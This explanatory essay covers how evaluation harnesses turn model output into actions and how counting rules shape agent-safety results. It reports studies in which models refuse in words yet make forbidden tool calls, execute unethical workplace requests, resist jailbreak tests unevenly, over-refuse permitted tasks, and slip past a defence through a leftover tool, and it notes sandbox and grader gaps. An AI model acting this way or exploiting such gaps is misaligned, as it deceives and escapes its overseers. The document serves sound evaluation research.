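# How evaluation harnesses turn model text into actions, and how that shapes what tests show

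## What stands between a model's text and an effect in the world?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Software converts the input into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The model generates new tokens one after another, and software turns them back into text. Nothing in this process opens a file, sends an email or deletes anything. Other software takes those actions by reading the model's text and acting on some of it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." AI agents built on such models now edit code and administer servers, and developers, government institutes and independent testers run evaluations to find out what these agents can do and how they behave.

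In an evaluation, the software that turns a model's text into actions is called the harness. It determines which text counts as a request for action, whether the request is carried out, what the action can affect, and how the result is scored. A finding such as "the model deleted the backups" is therefore about the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point.

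### The parts of a harness

Suppose an agent looks after a company's file server. The disk is nearly full, and the operator asks the agent to free up some space. The agent has three tools: `list_folder` shows a folder's contents and size, `delete_folder` removes a folder, and `ask_operator` sends the operator a question. After listing the disk, the agent decides to delete a large folder of backups.

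| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The part of the harness that prompts the model, offers it tools, manages its context and decides when to continue or stop | Sends the operator's request along with the three tools |
| Tool description | Text giving a tool's name, purpose and arguments | "Deletes a folder and everything in it. Argument: path" |
| Tool call | A piece of model output in an agreed format that asks the harness to run a named function with given arguments | `delete_folder` with the path `/backups` |
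| Parser | Code that reads the output and decides whether it contains a tool call, and which one | Finds the call in the model's reply |
| Executor | Code that runs a parsed call, or refuses to, and returns a result | Removes the folder, or only returns a message |
| Environment | The files, accounts or websites that the tools read and change | The file server, or a stand-in for it |
| Sandbox | An isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it | A disposable machine with a copy of the disk |
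| Grader | Whatever scores the run: code, another model or a person | Checks how much space is free, or which folder has gone |

Papers disagree on what these terms mean. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces "harness" to software testing, where it means the scripts and stand-ins that run a piece of code under controlled conditions. In machine learning, it came to mean a suite that gives a model standard tasks and grades it. The newest sense is the "agent harness", which surrounds a model while it works. By Macedo's definition, an agent harness must have a loop, a tool interface, management of the model's context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions.

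*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats "harness" and "scaffold" as near-synonyms. It distinguishes an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent, from an agent harness, which wraps a model. Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what exists before the run starts, such as the standing instructions and tool definitions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops that distinction because the software keeps rebuilding these while the agent runs. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes prompts, tools, memory and control logic under "harness" and lists the environment separately.

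From here on, "harness" means all the software around the model in an evaluation, including the environment and grader, and "scaffold" means only the part in the first row of the table. Macedo and OpenAI use "harness" to mean roughly the scaffold plus the parser and executor.

### One cycle of the agent loop

The scaffold begins by assembling a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what this contains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: standing instructions, a list of tool descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working folder, and then the user's message. Anthropic tells developers that Claude receives the tool description they wrote and the result they return, but never the code in between. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, an evaluator can rename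 a tool or rewrite its description without changing the underlying function (AI Security Institute, *Custom Tools*). A tool called `delete_folder` may therefore run code that erases a folder or a single line that returns the word "deleted", with the same description in both cases. If the scaffold offers no tool that can delete files, a model's plan to delete the backups has no effect.

Suppose the model then writes, "The backups take up most of the disk, so I will delete them." The output may stop there, or a tool call may follow. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows that Claude makes such a call in a separate block containing an identifier, the tool's name and its arguments, often after a sentence of ordinary prose in the same reply. A reader of the transcript may mistake the sentence for the deletion itself, but the harness acts only on the block.

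The parser then classifies the output as a final answer, a tool invocation or a malformed string, the three categories given by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. If the model wrote only the sentence, the parser treats it as a final answer, the loop ends and the backups stay where they are. If the model wrote a call but left out a bracket, the outcome depends on how the harness's author chose to handle malformed strings. One harness sends back an error message and lets the model try again, while another treats the broken call as ordinary prose and stops. If the call is well-formed, the run continues, but no folder has been changed yet.

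The harness then validates the call by checking that the tool exists and that the arguments fit its description. A call to `delete_folder` without a path fails this check. The harness can return a message naming the missing argument, and according to Anthropic, Claude will then retry two or three times with corrections before it apologises. The error may therefore only delay the deletion by one round.

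Many harnesses add a permission check. The AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* describes the one in Inspect, where the approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and has five options:

- approve the call;
- modify its arguments, for instance by narrowing `/backups` to `/backups/2019`;
- reject it, in which case the model receives a refusal with an explanation;
- escalate it to the next approver;
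- terminate the run.

A call with invalid arguments fails before any approver sees it, so a person who watches only the approval queue never learns that the model tried. After a modification the log holds two deletions, the one the model proposed and the one that ran. Some agents bring their own loop and run their own tools; for these, Inspect's log can show that an approver permitted a call, but not that the call ran. (Whether a rejected or broken call still counts as an attempt depends on the evaluator's counting rules.)

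If the call passes all these steps, the executor runs it. The same model text can then have different effects, depending on the environment the evaluator set up for the tool. A mocked tool returns "deleted" but leaves every file in place. In a sandbox, the tool does delete the folder, but the folder is a copy that would disappear with the sandbox after the test anyway. A tool connected to the company's real server destroys its real backups.

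Even when an evaluation uses a sandbox, some of it runs outside. Inspect itself stays outside and sends commands in, which the AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* recommends for security. The toolkit grades isolation by which tools the model has, how well the host machine is protected, and what the agent can reach over a network. But a tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it sends to the sandbox runs inside it, as the AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide warns. One of Inspect's built-in options, "local", has no sandbox at all and works directly on the evaluator's file system. Inspect's automatic set-up for Docker, a common program for running isolated containers, switches off network access. A custom set-up replaces that setting, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox likewise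 applies only to the built-in tool for shell commands, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

Execution can fail as well. If the agent lacks permission to remove the folder, Inspect reports the error to the model, which may try another way. That response is part of the agent's behaviour. If the connection to a remote sandbox drops, Inspect reports nothing to the model and marks the run as failed. This is an equipment failure, and an evaluator would be wrong to count it as restraint by the model.

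The result then goes back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the agent at step $t$ has a state $s_t$, made up of its full context and any stored memory. The harness gives the model a version of that state, $c(s_t)$, and the model's output $a_t$ is drawn from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$, the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs given that input. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the harness computes the next state from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$. The model receives only a report about the folder, as part of $o_t$, and never the folder itself. If a mocked tool and a real one both return "deleted /backups, 400 GB freed", and the rest of the context matches, the model gets the same input at the next step and its next output is drawn from the same probabilities.

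The function $c$ matters in long runs because a model can take in only so much text at once. Codex, for example, replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. If an early file listing carried the note "only copy, do not remove" and the shorter version omits it, the model chooses its later actions without seeing that note. The loop normally ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, though most scaffolds also stop at a limit on steps or cost.

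The last step is scoring. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. In its example, a booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. With the disk-cleaning agent, the transcript can show a harmful action that had no effect. A grader that searches the transcript for a call to `delete_folder` flags both the mocked deletion and the real one, while a grader that checks whether the folder still exists flags only the real one. A grader that measures only free space gives full marks even when the agent freed the space by destroying the backups.

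### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators run this loop to test either what a model can do with the best help available (a capability evaluation) or what it tends to do when it has a choice (a propensity evaluation). *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines the two in similar terms. On the file server, a capability evaluation would test whether the agent can free the space. A propensity evaluation would test whether it deletes the backups when deleting old log files or asking the operator would have been enough.

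*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) starts from a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A test therefore has to get the system to "try". If an agent fails because the scaffold gave it no way to see folder sizes, the failure reveals little about what it could do with a proper listing. Using tools, prompts and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* links elicitation to safety, since finding dangerous capabilities means testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

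OpenAI advises using the strongest credible set-up, with the tools, scaffolding and budget that a capable user would reasonably employ. A harness that retries failed actions and preserves state may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness, and OpenAI counts avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. But for ranking several models, a shared harness makes sense, though it may understate what some of them can do.

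A stronger test set-up is not automatically better for measuring propensities. An agent that is told to persist until the disk is half empty, and that no longer has `ask_operator`, may delete backups that it would have left alone in the product a company uses. The evaluator needs a set-up that represents the prompts, tools, permissions and alternatives of the deployment in question. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out commitments for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, calls part of this "external validity". Results have it when they can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test, and one way to support it is to document where the test environment differs from the real one.

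The mathematics differs too. Standard models of test performance compare ability with difficulty, and more ability always raises the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends those models to propensities such as risk aversion, and the later battery gives each task a lower and an upper bound, $[b_l, b_u]$, on the trait. The disk job would fit that scheme, since an agent fails it by being too timid to delete anything or too bold to ask first. To place a model on such a scale, the battery shifts the model's behaviour from −3 to +3 with system prompts, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation. Those prompts are part of the scaffold, so an evaluator who picks them carelessly may change the trait being measured.

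Harness errors are harder to handle when measuring propensities than when measuring capabilities. A weak harness usually makes a model look less capable than it is, so the score can serve as a lower bound, provided the agent has not cheated the grader. But an unrepresentative harness can make a propensity look stronger or weaker than it is, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

The two purposes overlap in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European code calls for elicitation that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse a model and the context in which its developer expects it to be used. The code's definition of elicitation covers propensities as well as capabilities, which allows a search for the worst behaviour a model can plausibly show alongside an estimate of its usual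 behaviour. OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should test propensities, and asks for more work on how the choice of harness affects the answer.

A propensity test is also informative only if the agent is capable enough to carry out the behavior being tested. If the agent writes `delete_folder` calls that the parser cannot read, the backups survive every run, and a grader that checks only the disk will score the agent as careful.

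## When does a model's output count as an attempted action?

In an invented example, an evaluator runs the disk-cleaning agent again, this time 100 times with a standing instruction never to delete the backups. In 40 runs, the model writes a well-formed call to `delete_folder` that targets the backups. In another 10, it writes recognisably the same call but leaves out a bracket, so the parser cannot read it. The remaining 50 runs contain no such call.

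The 40 well-formed calls differ among themselves. In 8 of them the same reply also contains a refusal, such as "I can't delete the backups". A permission check stops 6 of the 40. Another 4 get through the check and run, but they name a folder that does not exist, so they delete nothing. (The 6 and the 4 are different runs. The 8 refusals may fall anywhere among the 40.)

How often did the agent try to delete the backups? It depends on the counting rule.

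| Rule | Runs counted | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any call, readable or not | 40 + 10 | 50% | How often does the model go for the forbidden action, whatever its skill with the format? |
| Well-formed call | 40 | 40% | How often does it produce a request that a harness could run? |
| Executed call | 40 − 6 | 34% | How often do the model and the permission check together let the action run? |
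| Changed state | 34 − 4 | 30% | How often do the backups disappear? |
| Well-formed call, unless the text refuses | 40 − 8 | 32% | How often does the model act without objecting? |

One could also count an attempt whenever the model writes that it plans to act. The example doesn't specify what the model wrote in the other 92 runs, so we can't calculate a rate under this rule. The rule is useful for finding out what someone who reads only the prose would believe. But a model can say it will delete something and then stop, or say it won't and make the call anyway.

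A company deciding whether to put the agent on its server cares most about the 30, and probably also the 34, since the 4 misses were luck. Someone who wants to know what the model is inclined to do should look at the 40 or the 50, because the model deserves no credit for being stopped by the permission check or a dropped bracket. The 32 is harder to defend, since a refusal in the text does not cancel the call.

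From here on, an attempted action is one the model's output specifies, an executed action is one the harness ran, and an effective action is one that changed the environment. The example has 40 attempted, 34 executed and 30 effective actions. The 10 malformed calls are best reported separately from the 40. They are some evidence of what the model was trying to do, but a malformed call can be too garbled to show which action it specified. The next section covers why models produce such calls.

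### The denominator and the unit

The rate also depends on what the evaluator divides by. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) describes the rule for InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests agents on data containing malicious instructions. Evaluators report the share of outputs that parse, and calculate the attack success rate only among those. On the invented numbers, the attack success rate is 40 out of 90, or 44 per cent.

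*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents that operate Android phones, excludes runs in which the agent was too weak to reach the planted instruction. If the agent never managed to list the disk in 20 of the 50 quiet runs on the file server, excluding those runs would make the rate 40 out of 80, or 50 per cent. The table also includes a rate of 50 per cent, but it is calculated differently.

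Leaving in runs where the agent takes no useful action can inflate its safety score. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) classifies the outcome of every safety-critical moment as a safe action, an unsafe action or no useful action. A score that measures only whether the agent avoided harm therefore exceeds the true rate of safe actions by exactly the share of moments with no useful action.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) report results in *AGENTBOUNDARY* that show how large that share might be. They build families of four tasks around the same tools and workflow: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. They ran 1,000 families on 17 combinations of model and harness. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, passed the safety check on 78.7 per cent of the routine-looking forbidden tasks but completed only 4.6 per cent of the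 risky-looking permitted ones. GPT-5.5 scored 99.5 and 28.7 per cent on the same two measures. GPT-5.5's failures on the permitted tasks look more like excessive caution, since the same model completed 36.6 per cent of them with no loss of safety inside OpenClaw, an agent framework that pushes it to keep using tools.

*AGENTBOUNDARY* also shows how easily two counting rules get mixed. Its formal definition counts a run as unsafe if it "proposes or executes" a forbidden side effect, which corresponds to the 40. Its safety judge, a language model, checks whether executed calls carry material risk or cross a forbidden line, which corresponds to the 34. The two rules agree when nothing blocks a call, so the difference may not have affected the results here. Anyone who reuses the benchmark behind a permission check would have to choose between them.

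Benchmarks also differ in how they combine repeated runs of a task into one result. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives an agent five attempts at each task and credits it only if all five are free of violations. If each run of the file-server agent has an independent 40 per cent chance of a forbidden call, its chance of earning credit for a task is $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports an "attempted rate", which counts a task if the agent goes ahead without an explicit refusal in at least one of three runs. If that rate counted forbidden calls instead, the same agent would score $1 - 0.6^3 \approx 0.78$. The paper's actual rule is broader because it requires only the absence of a refusal, not a harmful call. Every open-source end-to-end model in the paper scores 100 per cent on it, which shows that these models do not refuse but gives little information about how much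 harm they would do.

### Refusing in words and calling anyway

In 2026, several groups found cases like the 8 runs with a refusal and a call in the same reply. Such cases are common in some models.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast. For each of six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, they created four or five mocked tools and seven requests for something the rules forbid, such as pulling identifiable patient records. Five of the seven requests used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its safety training. Every request ran under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to verify authorisation before any call, and one that urged it to call tools freely. The study produced 17,420 usable runs, including repeats, other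 variations and some legitimate requests as controls.

Fixed rules classed each call as forbidden or permitted before any block took effect, so the count of forbidden calls covers all attempts, whether or not they were blocked. Pattern matching determined whether the model's final message counted as a refusal, and a message that revealed planted personal data did not count. Under the cautious system prompt, 219 of roughly 4,500 runs (about one in twenty) still combined a refusal with a forbidden call, including some from each of the six models.

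Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text 266 times but made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7 per cent of the runs where it refused. Someone who audited only the final messages would therefore have badly misjudged how GPT-5.2 acted but been nearly right about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The paper describes these models as executing the forbidden action while refusing it, which goes further than the evidence supports. The refusal comes from the last message, after all the calls have finished, so a model may have made a query, seen the result and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira raise this possibility, but argue that such exploration is unlikely in the 167 cases with exactly one forbidden call (the other 52 had two), because the model made one call and stopped. That seems backwards, since a model that was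 exploring could be expected to make one query and then refuse.

In a third of the study's runs, software blocked the forbidden calls and stripped personal data from results. Much less personal data reached the models' answers, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often. No model's attempt rate changed by more than 4.5 percentage points, and the samples were too small to detect a change of less than about 10. An evaluator who counted only executed calls would have recorded a large improvement, even though the models' behaviour had not detectably changed.

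The second result is that most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over the other five models in avoiding forbidden calls came from not using the tools. With the neutral prompt, it avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of runs, against 21 to 33 per cent for the others, but it made no calls at all in 74 per cent of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden ones in only 11 to 24 per cent of cases. Not using the tools may reflect good judgement or reluctance, and a count of attempts does not distinguish between them.

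Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, largely avoid the timing problem by looking for the refusal in the same turn as the call. They gave seven small open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool to fetch the page, and counted only well-formed calls. Of these calls, 33.6 per cent came with a written refusal. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6 per cent for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

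Mistral-7B's zero is weak evidence that the model is safe. It called the tool on only 7.8 per cent of the requests, but it answered many of the others harmfully from memory, which a count of tool calls does not capture. In total, 67.2 per cent of its runs ended in a harmful response.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that refuses a request in ordinary chat also holds back when it has tools. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appears in three versions, one as plain chat, one with tools, and one with tools and added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. Twenty fixed rules define the forbidden tool calls. The paper measures the gap between chat and tool behavior as the share of requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call once tools were present, so a model cannot improve its figure merely by refusing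 more or less often overall.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Gap, normal prompt | Gap, pressure | Forbidden calls that disappeared when the refusal signal was restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 90% |

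These are all attempted calls, since the harness never ran any of them. They differ from the 8 runs in the invented example because the refusal and the call come from separate conversations. The wording also changes along with the tools, since the chat versions don't mention tools and the tool versions name particular ones. Gupta and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the difference to the tools alone.

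The last column comes from an experiment on the models' internals. The team recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it began its reply. They averaged these over harmful chat prompts and over benign ones, and took the difference as a direction:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}$$

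The refusal signal is how far a prompt's activations lie along $\hat{r}$. It was weaker with tools present in four of the five models, all but Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted forbidden calls fairly well. When one run with a forbidden call and one without were chosen at random, the run with the call had the weaker signal 76 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

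The team then set the signal back to its level in the chat version and let the model continue. This removed 13 to 34 per cent of the forbidden calls in four models and 90 per cent in Gemma, though Gemma had only about 40 cases. The models usually stopped calling tools altogether rather than switching to a safer call, and 80 to 96 per cent of the calls they still made were forbidden. So the signal has more to do with whether a model acts than with which action it takes. The name "refusal signal" is also doubtful for Qwen and Gemma, because deleting the direction made them refuse more in chat.

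Nawal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from training experiments. Fine-tuning on written refusals, with no tool calls in the data, cut harmful tool calls by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models that still used the tool for benign requests. In the other four models, the same fine-tuning damaged ordinary tool use. Refusing in text and withholding a tool call seem to be loosely related, to a degree that varies by model.

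### What happens when several rules meet one set of data

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) applies several counting rules to the same runs. It gave 30 models 108 unethical workplace requests, such as filtering job applicants by sex or deleting evidence before a lawsuit. Each request came in five languages, with each of five kinds of social pressure and with none, and under two system prompts, for a total of 194,400 runs. The 21 tools are deliberately generic, so a call to the tool for processing candidates can be harmless or discriminatory depending on its arguments.

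At least one tool call occurred in 17,791 runs. Excluding runs that only queried a database leaves 16,878, and also requiring at least one real argument leaves 16,822. A judge model then read the request, the reply and the calls, and labelled about 15,940 of these runs as harmful. Most of the others were defensive. In one, a model asked to hide a data breach reported the request to the compliance department. The team excluded the 32 runs that ended in malformed output, which makes no difference at this scale.

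The judge found a refusal or objection alongside the harmful call in 8.57 per cent of the 16,822 cases, but this estimate is imprecise. One author checked 83 Portuguese cases by hand, and correcting for the judge's errors in those cases gives 12.9 per cent, with an interval from 5 to 24 per cent. The category also includes objections that are not refusals. For example, when asked to bribe an environmental inspector, Qwen3-14B issued the payment and then warned that bribery was prohibited.

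During the runs, the models received simulated feedback. The team later replayed the calls in a mock company with invented candidates, employees and files to see what they might have done. Some 74 per cent of the cases changed something, including 69 per cent of those with a refusal or objection. But what counts as a change depends on each tool's code, which is inconsistent across tools. The file-deletion tool records a deletion even if no file matches the path, and the record-editing tool does not check that the record exists. The candidate-filtering tool does check for matches and removes nobody if there are none.

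Under the file-deletion rule, the 4 runs in the invented example that named a missing folder would count as changes, raising the count from 30 back to 34. Bonás and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading the replay as a success rate on real systems. Their tally of simulated effects also lists no transactions, which is hard to reconcile with the bribe.

### Is a call to a mocked tool an action at all?

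One might object that nearly all of these calls had no real effect. No one's records leaked in *Mind the GAP*, because there were no records. On this view, a call to a mocked tool is just text in an unusual format, and describing it as an action confuses a simulated act with a real one.

A call to a mocked tool has no real effect, so a report that says the agent "deleted" something there is false. But evaluators mostly count such calls to learn what the model chooses, and the model makes that choice before it gets a result. As long as the prompt and tool descriptions would read the same with a real tool, the mock cannot have influenced the first call. Cartagena and Teixeira add that in a real deployment the model's query would reach the data source as soon as it ran, whatever the model wrote afterwards.

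In one of their transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a jailbreak in an infrastructure task and resolved not to go along with it. It then reasoned that the tools had their own controls and that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission", and it made tool calls requesting four production passwords and keys. Nothing in that passage suggests that the model thought the tools were fake. Its reasoning does complicate the word "attempt", since it was relying on the controls to stop the call if the user lacked permission. The call still counts as an attempt because it would have gone through in a deployment without such controls.

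The reply has limits. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools return everything to anyone, with no login and no delay, and they concede that real obstacles might change what a model does. Mocked results can also be odd enough to reveal that the tools are fake. In *Lumen-bench*, Qwen3-32B filtered out single mothers, and the tool reported that 20 candidates were removed and 18 remained, though the later replay removed 8 out of 100. The model repeated the tool's figures to the user as fact, but that is weak evidence that it believed them. The first call in a run is more reliable evidence than later ones, because all the model has seen of the tool at that point is its description.

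None of these studies measured whether the models believed their tools were real, so the claim that a model often cannot tell real tools from simulated ones is based mainly on how harnesses work. If a model does suspect a simulation, its calls are weaker evidence of how it would act in deployment, and a later section discusses how much weaker. A well-formed call to a mocked tool counts only as an attempted action.

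### Exploratory calls, reversals and sequences

A read-only call does not count as an attempted harmful action. For example, the file-server agent has not attempted a deletion if it lists the backup folder and then decides to leave it alone. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, therefore gives every read-only call a zero. His scale grades a run by the worst thing the agent did, from L0 for no harm, through L1 for an attempt that a control blocked, to L6 for a chain of escalating harmful actions.

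This works for a folder listing but fails for a medical record, where reading is the harm. *Mind the GAP* instead treats any query to a sensitive source as a violation, but this also flags some runs with legitimate requests. Of its 3,887 control runs, which all used such requests, 3.8 per cent triggered the rules, and for DeepSeek V3.2 the figure was 14.2 per cent. In one case, DeepSeek checked the single logging setting it needed, then requested the entire configuration, including secrets, with no sign that it was trying to obtain them. Whether reading counts as an attempted action has to depend on what the agent reads, and the evaluator should decide this for each tool before the runs begin.

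An agent might delete backups, reconsider, and restore them from a snapshot. A grader that inspects the disk only at the end would miss the deletion. *BARC-Bench* classifies the run as unsafe because one harmful action at any point is enough, and it counts stopping to ask the user as deferral only if no unsafe action came first. Owiredu-Ashley's scale rates an action L2 if the environment allows it to be undone and L3 if it does not, regardless of whether the agent undoes it.

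*BARC-Bench* has the stronger case on safety, because the server had no backups for a while and the restoration might have failed. But a single unsafe label hides a difference in propensity between an agent that notices and repairs its mistake and one that moves on. A harness can easily record the deletion as executed and the repair as a separate event.

The "changed state" rule can also miss actions because final checks cover only the parts of the state that someone thought to inspect. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, which used GPT-4o mini, a defence removed the agent's access to dangerous tools, and the benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero. In one run, however, the agent had reached the attacker's address through a tool that the defence had left in place. The benchmark's final check covered only the usual channel, so it marked the run as safe.

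Judging calls one at a time fails when the harm comes from a sequence of them. If a server holds identical copies of the backups in two folders, deleting one is sensible housekeeping, but deleting both loses the data. Neither call is forbidden on its own, and it is not obvious which one was the attempt. *Mind the GAP* scores every call separately and so cannot detect such cases, as Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge. They give the example of a model that makes permitted queries to a patient list and a medication database, then combines the results into something restricted.

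Owiredu-Ashley's top level, L6, only partly covers this gap because it requires at least two actions that are each already harmful. Automated judges struggled to recognise even these chains. He had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash grade 188 runs from a plain description of the steps. Their grades agreed closely with his rule-based scores overall, but all three graded every true chain as L4, the level for a single action that affects someone else. There were only a handful of chains, so this may not hold in a larger sample. In the case of the duplicate backups, at least, checking the final disk would find the loss that a call-by-call count misses.

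## What happens when the tool parser misreads the model?

In 10 of the 100 runs of the disk-cleaning example, the parser could not read the model's forbidden call because a bracket was missing. On real benchmarks, mismatches between a model's output format and a parser have produced scores of zero for models that could score above 90 per cent.

### How a parser finds a call

The developer Armin Ronacher explains in *Better Models* (2026) that a model learns the format of its tool calls from examples in training. The model can deviate from that format unless other software restricts its output. Four tool-call formats are common.

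| Format | The deletion in that format | How the harness recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| JSON function call | `{"name": "delete_folder", "arguments": {"path": "/backups"}}` | An object with the agreed keys |
| Tagged text | `<run tool="delete_folder"><path>/backups</path></run>` | An opening and a closing tag |
| Code | `delete_folder("/backups")` in a short script | It runs the script, and the script makes the call |
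| Action line | `Action: delete_folder /backups` | A line that starts with an agreed word |

One format can contain another. According to Ronacher's reconstruction, Claude models put tags around a call and write simple arguments as plain text between them, but write a list of edits as JSON inside a tag. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for code, in which the model writes a Python script using functions that represent the tools, and the agent loop runs the script in a separate process.

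With "native" function calling, the model provider's server writes the tool descriptions into the prompt in the format the model was trained on, and parses the model's reply. With "prompted" calling, the evaluator puts the descriptions in the prompt, picks a format and supplies the parser.

A parser for JSON calls must first detect that the reply contains a call and extract it. In *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark of small models, the parser strips any code-block markers, takes everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, and loads the result as JSON. It then checks the tool's name, the presence of each expected argument and the arguments' values against a known right answer. A harness in ordinary use can only check them against the tool description. Some parsers also convert types, so that a tool expecting a number accepts "30" in quotation marks. Finally,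 the harness dispatches the call by passing the arguments to the named function.

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent replies:

`I'll clear the old backups. {"name": "delete_folder", "arguments": {"path": "/backups"}}`

A parser that requires the whole reply to be JSON fails at the first letter and drops the call. The brace-to-brace parser extracts the same call, and the harness runs it and deletes the folder.

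*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that unknowingly share a data store use each other's results. One version of the experiment had a strict parser, and Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote prose before its JSON. The parser rejected 309 of its replies, though a brace-to-brace parser would have accepted 308 of them. The harness ended an agent after two failures in a row, and all 50 of the model's runs dropped out of the results. In another version, with different prompts and the brace-to-brace parser, the model lost no runs, and its agents read each other's entries in all 50.

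But a loose parser can find calls the model didn't make. If the agent replies, `I won't run {"name": "delete_folder", "arguments": {"path": "/backups"}} because it would erase the only copy`, the strict parser correctly finds no call, while the brace-to-brace parser extracts one and the harness deletes the backups. A count of refusals that come with a forbidden call would then wrongly include this run, even though the model only quoted the call.

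Lenient scoring can also credit a model with a skill it lacks. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) compared two small models, with 600 million and 1 billion parameters. A lenient harness gave them almost the same scores, but on real training examples the smaller model produced the right call in all 6 trials and the larger one in none. The larger model assigned a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 to the marker that opens a call.

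### What the harness does with a call it cannot read

Even a low error rate matters when an agent makes many calls. Suppose each call has an independent 2 per cent chance of being unreadable and a run takes 50 calls. Without retries, the share of runs free of parse errors is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

With one retry that fails independently at the same rate, the harness loses a call only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. The share of runs that lose no call is then

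$$0.9996^{50} \approx 0.98.$$

If a lost call ends the run, a model that could finish the task every time would score 36 per cent under one rule and 98 per cent under the other.

Retries are often not independent, though. Abrahamsson and colleagues' harness retried by sending the identical request again, and it ended 138 Claude Haiku agents when the retry also failed. Those agents account for 276 of the 309 rejected replies. The retry worked in the other 33 cases, so about four in five retries failed. With retries failing that often, a 2 per cent error rate per call would leave only about 45 per cent of 50-call runs intact.

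Sending the model an error message should help more than repeating the request, but models differ in how well they use one. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) found that many models get stuck repeating a call when a tool keeps returning errors. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced the result of each model's first call with an error, such as a timeout or malformed data, and scored what the model did next. Accuracy across 21 models fell by roughly 30 per cent. A test that returns errors therefore measures recovery as well as the original skill. In a propensity test, returning an error also gives the model a second chance to choose. An agent that wrote a broken deletion call might ask the operator on its next turn, and a count of readable calls would miss the attempted deletion.

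A harness can instead repair the call silently. Ronacher read the compressed code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and found that it accepts alternative argument names, converts types, fixes broken character codes and discards unknown fields. The open-source coding agent Pi rejects calls with unknown fields. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add invented fields, such as `requireUnique`, to Pi's edit calls, although the edits in the calls he inspected were correct. Older Claude models don't do this. He hypothesizes that the newer models were trained in a harness like Claude Code, where stray fields were not penalized. If so, an evaluator who tests these models in a strict harness will see errors that most Claude Code users never notice.

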